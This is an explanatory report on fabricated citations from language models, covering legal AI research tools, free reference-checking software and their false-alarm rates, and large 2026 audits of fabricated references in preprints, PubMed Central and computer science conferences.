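Vincent AI, the safer tool, did not produce better work overall. According to LawSites, o1-preview improved quality by about 10% to 28% on four of the six assignments, compared with 8% to 15% for Vincent AI, and only o1-preview made the legal analysis noticeably deeper. Law360 reports that Vincent AI reduced accuracy on one assignment. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest combining a reasoning model with retrieval, which many products have since done.

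Law firms and the two universities involved paid for the trial. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to their products but contributed no money.

Clio, which now sells Vincent, makes a more modest claim in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* It says that retrieval shifts concern away from invented authorities and toward real ones that the tool mischaracterizes or overstates. This is close to what Magesh and colleagues found, and notable coming from a vendor.

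### What the collections leave out

The clearest sign that a narrow collection leaves more questions unanswered comes from Ask Practical Law AI. It gave no complete answer to 62% of questions, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI and 25% for Westlaw's tool, both of which had access to cases and statutes. Magesh and colleagues attribute the difference to its smaller set of documents. However good its practice guides may have been, they were not written to answer most of these questions. The products also differ in other ways, so coverage may not explain the whole gap of about 40 points.

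Refusals were much rarer in the Vals test. Alexi reported that it could not find the right documents for two questions. Midpage and ChatGPT each reported this for eight, even though ChatGPT could search the whole web. When ChatGPT could not find the right documents, it often answered from memory anyway, which sometimes earned it partial credit but would be risky in a court filing.

Refusals also don't help when a tool fails to detect that something is missing and answers anyway. One Vals question was how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. The expected answer was three: Colorado, Maryland and New York, with a note that Colorado had repealed its program effective July 2025. None of the specialist tools found Colorado, and some found no states. ChatGPT found two of the three but cited an article instead of the laws.

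The specialist tools all correctly answered another question, about campaign contribution limits for 2025 and 2026. ChatGPT did not answer it and suggested visiting the Federal Election Commission's website. So the open web was not always better for recent information, although ChatGPT did better on sources for that type of question overall.

Vals AI did not test the domain filters in web search tools, but these examples suggest that a filter's effect depends on the question. A filter that allowed only official government sites would have blocked the article that ChatGPT used for the hospital question. It might have led the model to the statutes, as the graders wanted, or left it with no answer. The same filter would have done no harm for the question about contribution limits, since the Federal Election Commission publishes the answer.

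In science, the best-known counterpart to the legal tools is OpenScholar, which Asai and colleagues described in *Nature* in February 2026. It finds passages in about 45 million open-access papers and writes an answer that cites them. Asai and colleagues found that GPT-4o without search fabricated 78% to 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar cited about as accurately as human experts. As with the legal tools, a model without search is a weak baseline. The result is good evidence for giving a model papers to read, but it doesn't show that the collection has to be closed.

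*How LLMs Cite* puts the open-access share of the literature at about 50% to 55% in a typical field. A system limited to open-access papers, such as OpenScholar, could therefore miss nearly half of the relevant papers, and more in fields that publish mainly in subscription journals.

However, a model citing from its training data has a similar bias. Depending on the model, 77% to 92% of the citations that Naser's software confirmed as real were open access. The median confirmed paper had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. Removing the allowlist does not give a reader the whole literature if the model mostly cites famous open-access papers. A search of a large open-access collection could well turn up more obscure work than the same model would cite without searching.

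The evidence has a larger gap on works in other languages. Magesh et al. and Vals AI asked only about US law, where the commercial databases are strongest. A court in a smaller country, or a researcher who needs work published in Portuguese or Korean, cannot assume a vetted collection will cover their sources nearly as well.

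## Tests of tools that check references after writing

Open verification lets a writer cite a Portuguese or Korean paper that no vetted collection contains, but the checker still has to find a record of that paper and decide whether the record and the reference describe the same work. Researchers released several free tools for this in 2026. The few tests comparing them suggest that most catch the majority of bad references but flag too many genuine ones for anyone to act on a flag alone.

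### How a checker works

The software first has to extract the references from the document, which is difficult. Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, describe building Hallucinator, a free checker for academic PDFs. They found no existing program that did this reliably, so they wrote their own rules for 20 reference formats, including rules for rejoining words split across two lines.

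Next, the checker splits each reference into fields. *HalluCiteChecker* uses a small neural network that labels each word as part of the title, the author list, the journal name or one of 15 other fields. If the network labels the journal name as part of the title, the title may match nothing and a genuine reference will look fake.

The next step is usually to look up a DOI or an arXiv number, which is quick but limited on its own. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, only 46% of genuine references had a DOI, and a checker that used DOI lookup alone caught 22% of the fabrications. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) argues that checking web addresses catches every category of fabrication in Ansari's NeurIPS collection, because each produces a nonexistent or invalid address. That seems wrong, since some of those references have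 working arXiv numbers that belong to other papers.

Most checkers depend on a title search because references often abbreviate the names of authors and journals but usually give titles in full. HalluCiteChecker compares each title with local copies of three computer science collections and accepts it if a match requires changing no more than about a tenth of the characters, so a long title with one wrong word could pass. The tool runs on a laptop without an internet connection, so reviewers do not have to upload confidential manuscripts. It also uses no generative AI, which some conferences restrict in peer review.

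Other tools search more widely when the first result is doubtful. Abbonato (2026) presents CheckIfExist, a free web tool that starts with Crossref. If the best match scores below 70 out of 100 or has an obvious problem, the tool also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists. Names that appear in the reference but in none of the databases lower the score.

Some checkers end with a web search. In *RefChecker*, Russinovich describes a tool that sends a reference to a language model with web search if no index contains the work, if its identifier leads to a different paper or if its link fails. The tool also does this if the reference lists at least three authors and fewer than 60% of them match. The model then rates the reference as likely, uncertain or unlikely to be fabricated. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used the tool to audit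 conference papers and put the cost of one large scan at about four cents a paper.

A checker's results also depend on how much evidence it requires before labeling a reference fake. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of AI survey papers, presumes that a cited work exists until several attempts to find it have failed. Hallucinator leaves the final decision to a person. It provides a Google Scholar link for each suspect reference because Google blocks automated searches of Scholar, which Stringhini and Blackburn consider by far the most comprehensive database.

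### One scoring rule worked through

Naser's study of ten models, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used a scoring rule simple enough to work through by hand:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A citation is "confirmed" if its highest score in any index is 80 or more, "probable" if it is 65 to 79, and hallucinated if it is lower. In the main results, Naser also counts the probable group as hallucinated.

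When Stringhini and Blackburn asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a survey paper, it cited "Detecting malicious web links and identifying their attack types", a real 2011 paper by Choi, Zhu and Lee. Claude gave the right title, year and venue but credited the paper to seven other people. The table compares a correct reference, Claude's incorrect one and a correct reference shortened to the first four words of the title.

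| Reference | Title | Authors | Year | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, full title | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | Confirmed |
| Chimeric, with seven wrong authors | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 | Confirmed |
| Genuine, shortened title | 27 | 20 | 20 | 67 | Probable |

The chimera passes even though every author is wrong. Any reference with the exact title and year of a real paper would also pass, because authors are worth only 20 points. The shortened reference contains no false information, but it would count as hallucinated in Naser's main results.

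Other checkers would treat the same chimera differently. HalluCiteChecker ignores authors by default, so it would accept the reference if its databases contain the title. Hallucinator requires the authors to match and would flag it. RefChecker would send it to web search because none of the authors match. CheckIfExist subtracts half a point for each percentage point that author similarity falls below 100%, so the score would drop from 100 to 50 before any further penalties.

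Naser tested the rule by having GPT-4.1 mini, with web search, check three sets of 75 citations. The model judged all 75 of the confirmed citations to be real, along with 71 of the probable ones and 8 of those that scored too low to count as either.

The 71 probable citations matter more than those eight false alarms, because the probable group makes up 58.3% of the citations that the main results count as hallucinated. If the samples are representative, about 60% of all the citations counted as hallucinated are real papers, and the overall fabrication rate is closer to 17% than to the reported 41.7%. This estimate is rough because the samples were small and the judge was another language model. It also doesn't correct for the citations that models apparently picked from a supplied list, which lower the overall rate. Still, the lower cutoff of 65 looks like the better choice for measuring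 how often models invent papers.

### Five tools and three documents

Developers' tests of their own tools often reveal little about false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* was tested only on 100 references already known to be fake. Kim and colleagues note that CheckIfExist was released without any accuracy figures.

Badalova and Mayr made an independent comparison of five tools in July 2026. They ran the tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand, of which they judged 33 problematic and 71 genuine. One of the tools, HalRef, looks for agreement among four databases.

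| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the genuine ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most problems. HalRef did no better than chance in this test, flagging genuine references slightly more often than problematic ones. The other four tools were roughly twice as likely to flag a problematic reference as a genuine one. The illustrative checker described earlier was 19 times as likely, and even its flags were mostly wrong at a base rate of 0.2%.

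These figures are too uncertain to rank the tools. The references came from three documents, and one of them supplied 26 of the 33 problems. A single awkward layout could have caused dozens of errors. HalRef, for instance, is designed for PDFs in the style of computational linguistics conferences. HalluCiteChecker searches only computer science collections.

Badalova and Mayr also define "problematic" broadly, to include wrong venues, faulty DOIs and confusion about whether a paper has been published, as well as works that do not exist. HalluCiteChecker only checks whether a title exists, so it had little chance of catching some of these problems. RefChecker reports small errors, such as a wrong year, as well as likely fabrications. If Badalova and Mayr counted those warnings as flags, some of RefChecker's 36 false alarms were about small errors rather than fabrication.

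Hallucinator had a far lower false alarm rate in its developers' own test. Stringhini and Blackburn ran it on 50 NeurIPS papers known to contain fabricated references. It flagged 172 of 2,649 references, and they confirmed by hand that 107 of these were fabricated. The other 65 were false alarms, or about 2.6% of the genuine references, compared with 39% in Badalova and Mayr's test. The developers may have judged their own software more leniently, but they had also spent months adjusting it to computer science papers and were looking for a narrower set of errors.

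Of the 65 false alarms, 32 occurred because the software misread the PDF or failed to match the text it extracted. In another 23, the author lists differed for an innocent reason, such as a company report that one source credits to the company and another to its staff. Only 10 were real works that the tool could not find anywhere. A conference could probably avoid many of these false alarms by asking authors for their bibliography files, which Hallucinator can read directly, instead of extracting references from PDFs.

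### CiteAudit and commercial checkers

*CiteAudit* provides a much larger test, with 6,475 real references and 2,967 fakes. The researchers made 2,500 of the fakes by altering real references, changing the title in 1,000, the authors in 1,000, and the venue, year or identifier in 500. The changes ranged from replacing one technical term in a title to replacing the whole author list. The remaining 467 came from papers and preprints on sites such as OpenReview and arXiv. At least two of the researchers reviewed every reference, and they dropped any they could not agree on.

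They tested their own checker, six language models and GPTZero, a company that sells detectors for AI-written text and fabricated references.

| Checker | Real-world fakes caught (of 467) | Genuine references flagged, real-world set (of 2,889) | Genuine references flagged, generated set (of 3,586) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own checker | 444 (95%) | 149 (5%) | 136 (4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 (78%) | 1,379 (48%) | 0 (0%) |
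| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 (75%) | 412 (14%) | 511 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 (75%) | 756 (26%) | 3,364 (94%) |
| GPTZero | 338 (72%) | 1,358 (47%) | 623 (17%) |
| Qwen3-Next | 234 (50%) | 1,104 (38%) | 1,370 (38%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95 (20%) | 757 (26%) | 940 (26%) |
| Llama 3.3 | 83 (18%) | 306 (11%) | 381 (11%) |

A commercial model and GPTZero each flagged nearly half of the genuine references in the real-world set. Only about one in five of GPTZero's flags there was correct, even though 14% of the references were fake, a much higher share than in most published work. Stringhini and Blackburn's test gives some support to GPTZero's detection rate. Hallucinator found 107 fabrications still in the NeurIPS papers, and GPTZero had listed 71 of them, about two-thirds.

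The other results in the table warrant more caution. GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the genuine references in one set and none of the 3,586 in the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 26% to 94%. The researchers do not explain these differences, but they found that some models did not reliably search when used through web interfaces, even when told to. The results may therefore depend on whether a model searched at all.

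The false-alarm rates of Gemini, Qwen, Mixtral and Llama are also suspiciously similar across the two sets, each differing by less than 0.04 percentage points. Because the sets contain different references, chance alone should usually produce gaps of half a point or more. The researchers treat the similarity between the sets as evidence that their artificial fakes are realistic, but agreement this close in four models is very unlikely to be luck. Someone should rerun the test before a conference relies on it.

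CiteAudit's own checker scored high, but its developers ran the test, so the result is weaker evidence than an independent test would give. The checker's rules also don't quite match the benchmark's. The benchmark counts a reference as fake if a genuine author has been removed or the year changed, while the checker accepts shortened author lists and a two-year gap between a preprint and its published version. This tolerance is sensible, since many people would call such errors sloppy rather than fabricated.

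### Language models as checkers

Kim and colleagues tested a wider range of models in HALLMARK, a benchmark of 2,526 references with 14 kinds of error. They first had twelve models judge the references without searching. On the main test set, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged the fewest genuine references, 5%, but caught fewer than half of the fabrications. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged the most, 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 struck the best balance, catching about 91% of fabrications and flagging about 16% of genuine references. If 2% of references were fabricated, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, about 16% of the references flagged by the most precise model would be fabrications.

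Database access helped less than one might expect because it also increased false alarms. When GPT-5.1 could search Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, it caught 97% of fabrications, up from 84%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 48%. Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate increased more sharply, roughly tripling to 43% with a lookup tool. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match.

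False-alarm rates were also unstable. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7% to 15% between May and September 2026, which Kim and colleagues attribute to changes in the hosted service. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it treated unfamiliar work as fake. The two Claude models showed no such rise on recent papers, but an editor who tests a checker on older papers could badly underestimate its false-alarm rate on new submissions.

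The best results came from a rule-based checker that handled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to Sonnet 4.6, a language model that could search. The combination caught 99% of fabrications with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. Kim and colleagues regard this result as an upper bound because they developed the rule-based checker alongside the benchmark. If 0.2% of references were fabricated, only about one flag in 20 would point to an actual fabrication at these rates.

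The tools' ranking also depends on what counts as a fabrication. Four of the 14 error types involve a real work with some wrong details. If flagging those counts as a false accusation, the rule-based checker alone ranks above the combination. A conference therefore has to decide which errors to punish before it can choose the best tool.

### Checks that need no index

A checker can look for signs of fabrication without searching a database. One method is to ask several models the same question and keep only the papers that more than one of them cites. In Naser's data, 16.5% of the titles that only one model cited matched an index record, compared with 87.4% of those that two models cited and 95.6% of those that three or more cited. Repeating a prompt with one model also helped. Of the titles that appeared in only one of three runs, 28.6% matched a record, compared with 88.9% of those that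 appeared at least twice.

The explanation is plausible because a model that has learned a real paper's details will tend to reproduce them, while invented details vary from one attempt to the next. But the 95.6% may be too high. If it includes the task in which every model chose from the same supplied list, much of the agreement involved papers that the researcher had provided. Agreement between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano is also weaker evidence than agreement between models from different companies, because these two related models overlapped far more in their citations than most pairs did.

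Requiring models to agree also favors famous papers. A specialist paper that only one model cites would fail the filter even if it were exactly what the reader needed. The method is therefore useful for quickly listing well-known work, but poor for judging someone else's bibliography.

Naser also trained a classifier that reads only the text of a reference, using 27 features such as the length of the title and the number of authors. Fabricated references listed an average of 1.81 authors, compared with 2.07 for confirmed ones, and 5% of them included "et al.", compared with 22% of confirmed ones. When given a random pair of one fabricated and one confirmed reference, the classifier ranked the fabricated one as more suspicious 87.6% of the time. For references from models left out of its training data, the average was 83.4%, and the lowest result was 67.2%, for Kimi K2.5.

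The classifier's performance is impressive for a program that looks nothing up, but its labels came from Naser's scoring rule, so it probably learned in part to recognize real papers that the rule had failed to confirm. It would also be easy to fool, since adding a few authors makes a fake look more genuine, and it could cast suspicion on honest writers who cite short, single-author works. Naser suggests using it to decide which references to look up first and estimates that this would save 40% to 60% of database searches. That use is reasonable as long as nobody treats a low score as proof of fabrication.

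### Checking legal citations

Legal citations are easier to look up than academic ones because most published US decisions have a volume and page number. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the free case-law database CourtListener, launched a legal citation lookup service in 2024. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024), the service accepts about 50 pages of text at a time, extracts the citations and compares them with a database of nearly ten million.

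A matching page number does not prove that the cited case exists. A lookup of the page given for *Varghese* would find a genuine case with a different name, so a checker must compare names too. If the comparison is too strict, however, it can reject real cases. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a reporter's test of a commercial checker built on CourtListener. The checker caught the invented cases but also rejected some real ones because the brief had abbreviated their names, for example with "Dep't" for "Department".

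The reporter also found that the checker could not confirm real cases cited only by a Westlaw number. Lawyers often cite unpublished decisions this way because no printed volume contains them. The checker gave these cases the same "not found" message as the invented ones, which could lead a hurried judge or opposing lawyer to make a false accusation.

The lookup service also does not check statutes, law journals or short references back to an earlier citation, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup*. LLRX's *Is Better Case Law Data Fueling a Legal Research Boom?* noted gaps in CourtListener's coverage of tribal law, which is patchy even in the major commercial databases. CourtListener concentrates on US law, so a genuine French or Australian judgment would usually have to be checked in a different database.

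Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who tracks court cases involving AI fabrications around the world, has built another automated checker, PelAIkan. Like any such tool, it can confirm a foreign or unpublished decision only if it can access a source that contains the decision.

Since May 2026, AI systems have been able to run these checks themselves. *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (O'Diah, 2026) describes a connector that lets Claude and other AI agents search the database and verify citations. An agent could correct an invented case before a lawyer sees the draft. It would need clear instructions for cases that CourtListener lacks, or it might replace a good unpublished authority with a weaker published one.

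### Checking quotations and claims

The tests above measure whether a reference matches a real work. CiteAudit, too, checks only bibliographic details, although its full title includes the question "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?"

Software that searches a source for a quotation should ignore line breaks and differences in punctuation, and allow for the ellipses and square brackets that writers use to mark changes. The main obstacle is access, since a checker can search a court opinion on CourtListener but not a journal article behind a paywall. If it can search only the abstract and doesn't find the quotation, the quotation may still appear in the rest of the paper.

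The closest result in this literature on judging whether a source supports a claim comes from CiteME, a 2024 benchmark that *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites. Models had to identify the work cited in a passage from a paper. The models of the time got 4% to 18% right, an agent with search tools got 35%, and human experts got about 70%. Today's models would almost certainly do better. The task also differs from claim checking, where the tool is given the source to read.

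Stringhini and Blackburn expect that careful use of AI can confirm whether a paper contains a claim, and they plan to work on this next. A useful tool would show the passage it relied on, so that a person could check the result in a minute or two.

A claim checker's accuracy will be hard to measure because people disagree about what a source supports. The graders in Magesh and colleagues' study disagreed on 15% of the answers they both read. A claim checker that disagreed with one expert that often might be as reliable as a second expert, but it would still raise several disputed flags on almost any paper with 50 references.

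## Large audits of references in published papers

Four teams published large audits in 2026 that help measure the base rate, the share of references that are fabricated before any check. All four found that fabricated references are still rare but have become more common since ChatGPT appeared. Their estimates of the rate differ widely, mostly because they counted different things.

### Estimating from unmatched titles

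The broadest audit is *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhenyue Zhao and five colleagues, including Paul Ginsparg, the founder of arXiv. It covers 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN (a server for working papers, mainly in the social sciences) and PubMed Central (a free archive of biomedical articles). At first, 4.9% of the references had no match in the team's index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex records. Further steps cut that share to 2.33% and then to 1.54%, and the team searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

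Even after all that, an unmatched title is weak evidence of fabrication. Papers contained unmatched references long before chatbots. Zhao and colleagues therefore used papers from before 2023 to work out how many unmatched references to expect, and attributed only the excess to language models. In simplified form:

estimated fabrication rate = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate expected from pre-2023 papers

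By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were fabricated, along with 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. The team estimates a total of 146,932 fabricated references across the four collections for 2025.

This method can estimate how many references in a large set are fabricated, but not which ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1.2% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.6% are now. A batch of 10,000 new references would then contain 160 unmatched ones, about 40 of them fabricated. An editor who accused the author of every unmatched reference of fabrication would be wrong three times out of four. Similarly, epidemiologists can estimate how many deaths a heat wave caused by comparing it with a normal summer, but the comparison doesn't show which deaths those were.

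The estimate also assumes that the expected rate is right, but slow indexing could make that rate wrong. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that Semantic Scholar contained more than 96% of the papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2020, but a smaller share of later submissions because some had not yet been indexed. Papers written in 2025 cite more recent work than papers written in 2020, so some of their unmatched references may be too new to have been indexed.

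Slow indexing probably isn't the main explanation, though. Zhao and colleagues found higher fabrication rates in arXiv subfields where authors use more AI to write. Slow indexing could explain this difference, since fast-moving subfields may both use more AI and cite more new papers. But individual papers whose style suggests AI assistance also had higher rates, which is harder to explain by indexing.

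Another weakness pushes the estimate down, because matching by title misses chimeras that combine a real title with invented authors.

Most of the increase came from papers with only a small share of unmatched references, so removing the worst papers would leave most of the problem in place. Solo authors and small teams had the highest rates. The real researchers named in fabricated references tended to be prominent, and men were overrepresented among them. The genuine references in the same papers also favored prominent authors more than the reference lists of similar papers did, which suggests that the models influenced the choice of real sources too.

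### Checking references against PubMed

Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and two colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, and judged references one at a time. They started with 125.6 million references in 2.47 million open-access papers added to PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 18, 2026. They kept the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed ID, the number that identifies an article in PubMed.

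Software compared each reference with the record for its ID and flagged mismatches. A first filter removed mismatches caused by errors in extracting the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, then removed references whose titles looked like sloppy versions of real ones. The team searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated only if its title appeared in none of them.

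This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), 91% of the papers with fabricated references had only one or two. In a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, however, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Eleven papers that shared the same two core authors contained 15 fabricated references in total. All 11 appeared in a single surgical journal in one year, yet the fabricated references concerned gene editing, nanovaccines and gut bacteria. That pattern suggests a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts, so careless use of chatbots may not account for every case.

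The rate for review articles was 57% higher than for other papers, at 16.7 per 10,000 compared with 10.6. These figures seem to count affected papers, since 11.4 of every 10,000 papers in the whole audit were affected. Topaz told 林 (2026), in the Chinese news report *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that reviews have longer reference lists. A longer list has more chances to include a fabrication, so the rate per reference may be no higher in reviews.

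Three reviewers examined a sample of 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts, and their results put the precision of the audit's flags at 91%. Since the overall base rate was about one reference in 24,000, the system must have wrongly flagged only about one genuine reference in 270,000. Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem, because at this scale even a tiny error rate produces a huge number of them.

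The filters solved that problem but may have made the system miss some fabrications, and the validation did not measure how many it missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

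The team also did not check the 23% of references without a PubMed ID. Most of these were to websites, books and reports, but an invented article would often fall into this group because it has no PubMed ID.

Some fabricated references do carry a real identifier. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 fabricated references on mental health. Of these, 21 led to unrelated real articles and 12 did not work. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suggested that publishers or PubMed Central may instead have attached real identifiers to fabricated references by automatically matching them to similar records, though nobody seems to have confirmed this. Either way, the audit would detect only fabrications linked to a real article.

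### Why the two audits give different rates

One paper in 277, or 0.36%, is a share of papers, while the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central is a share of references. The two percentages are therefore not directly comparable, and the gap between them is easier to see when both use the same unit.

| Comparison | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues, PubMed Central | Ratio |
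|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | 0.36% of papers, early 2026 | 0.27% of references, August 2025 | Not comparable |
| Both as a share of references | 0.0042% of those checked, 2023 to early 2026 | 0.27% | About 65 |
| Similar periods | 0.013% of those checked, late 2025 | 0.27% | About 21 |
| All references, counting unchecked ones as genuine | 0.010%, late 2025 | 0.27% | About 27 |

The period matters because the first audit's total includes 2023, when fabrications were still very rare. For the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The average paper had about 39 checkable references, which gives the 0.013% in the third row. Using late 2025 slightly understates the gap because the rate was still rising after August.

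Differences in which references were eligible probably explain much of the remaining gap between the two audits. The average paper also had about 12 references without a PubMed ID. If 1.1% of those were fabricated, both audits could be right. That rate is high, but not absurd for the group where invented articles are most likely to end up.

The two teams also defined fabrication differently. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if it had a mismatched ID and a title that no database contained, so they probably missed many fabrications. Zhao and colleagues counted the whole excess of unmatched titles, which may include some genuine new papers. Both teams searched Google Scholar, which now lists some works that exist only as citations in other papers, so both may have accepted a few fabricated references as real.

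The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum. An editor choosing a checker should rely more on the higher estimate, because the checker will process every reference in a manuscript, with or without a PubMed ID. At a rate of 0.27%, 4.9% of the flags from the illustrative checker described earlier would be correct. At the *Lancet* team's late-2025 rate, only about 0.25% would be correct. The checker looks more promising for SSRN, where the rate is 1.91% and about 27% of flags would be correct.

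### Computer science conferences

Two other audits covered leading conferences in AI and computer security. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their software searched for each title in DBLP, Google Scholar and the wider web, and flagged 2,530 references without a close match. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking these by hand and found that 1,301 were genuine academic works, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Of the invalid references, 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with seriously wrong details.

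The 739 invalid references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. The data start in 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had at least one invalid reference, and the share rose to 1.61% in 2025. If the earlier errors continued at the same rate, they would account for more than half of the 2025 figure.

A 2022 paper cites an untraceable work, "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 conference. The researchers checked that conference's full proceedings and found no such paper. ChatGPT didn't exist when the 2022 paper appeared, so not every nonexistent work in a reference list comes from a chatbot.

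People also spread errors by copying. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for AugMix, a well-known paper on image recognition. Xu and colleagues found that the citation button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers and their reviews, produced the wrong title.

The researchers' count of invalid references, about one in 3,000, is probably far too low, and they describe it as a conservative lower bound. To look for misses, they checked 400 references that the software had accepted and found none that were invalid. But that result is compatible with up to about 0.75% of accepted references being invalid, which would be more than 16,000 references, or 22 times as many as they found.

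Russinovich and colleagues found a much bigger problem when they ran RefChecker on accepted papers from ICLR, NeurIPS, USENIX Security and ICML, another machine-learning conference. They counted a reference as failed if the work did not exist or if its author list was substantially wrong, but ignored errors in the venue or year. Usually fewer than 1% of references failed, but roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two likely fabrications, and some had five or more. A few of the affected papers had won awards.

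The two audits conflict most clearly on USENIX Security. Xu and colleagues found 11 affected papers there in six years. Even if all 11 had appeared in 2025, they would make up 2.5% of that year's papers, half the share in which Russinovich and colleagues found at least two fabrications.

Much of this is probably because the software in the first audit compared only titles, so it could not catch invented authors, the error that language models make most often.

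False alarms could also explain some of the gap. If RefChecker wrongly flagged 0.7% of genuine references at random, about one in twenty papers with 50 references would have at least two flags even if nobody had fabricated anything. Badalova and Mayr's small test found a much higher false-alarm rate for RefChecker, although that rate probably included warnings about minor errors. The result for the two conferences therefore depends on how accurate RefChecker was on these papers.

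GPTZero's scan of NeurIPS 2025 found a lower rate, about 1%. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the company checked 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and found at least 100 confirmed fabrications in 51 of them, though Ansari counts 53 papers. The list is incomplete, since Stringhini and Blackburn found more fabrications in the same papers. The share of affected papers was therefore probably above 1%, but whether it was 2% or more than 5% depends largely on how one counts references with wrong authors.

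| Audit | Papers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Four collections, August 2025 | Unmatched titles above the expected rate | 0.21% to 1.91% of references |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, early 2026 | References with a mismatched PubMed ID and a title found nowhere | 0.36% of papers |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight conferences, 2025 | Untraceable works and seriously wrong details, checked by hand | 1.61% of papers |
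| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists | About 5% of papers, with at least two each |

Smaller audits also point to a recent rise. *HalluCitation Matters* found nearly 300 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them in 2025. At SIGCSE, a computing-education conference, *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed three fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 ones. Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) reports that the share of Dutch articles with citations to nonexistent publications has increased sevenfold since ChatGPT was released.

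### What moderators and reviewers catch

Every paper in the conference audits had passed peer review, so reviewers miss some fabrications. Zhao and colleagues followed references through two existing checks to estimate how many fabrications get past them.

The first was arXiv's moderation, in which volunteers and software screen papers before posting. The team obtained 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the fabrication rate in rejected manuscripts had reached 2.2%, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators reject only a small share of submissions, and the team estimates that 78.8% of fabricated references got through.

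If these figures cover the same period, the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all submitted references and 21% of the fabricated ones. That is a decent result for a process not designed to check references. Moderators presumably rejected weak papers for other reasons, and those papers often had bad references too. The 21% is therefore weak evidence of how many fabricated references moderators could catch if they looked them up.

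The second check was journal review. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained after any corrections by reviewers, editors and authors.

The true survival rate could be lower than this figure. To follow references from one version to the next, the researchers had to decide which ones were fabricated, and their main method can't do that. Some of the unmatched references may be to genuine but obscure works, which authors were right to keep. The sample also leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so the figure shows how often reviewers got references corrected but not how often they kept a bad paper out.

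Among biomedical journals ranked by impact, the top tenth had markedly lower rates of fabricated references and the bottom tenth had markedly higher ones. Rates in between varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

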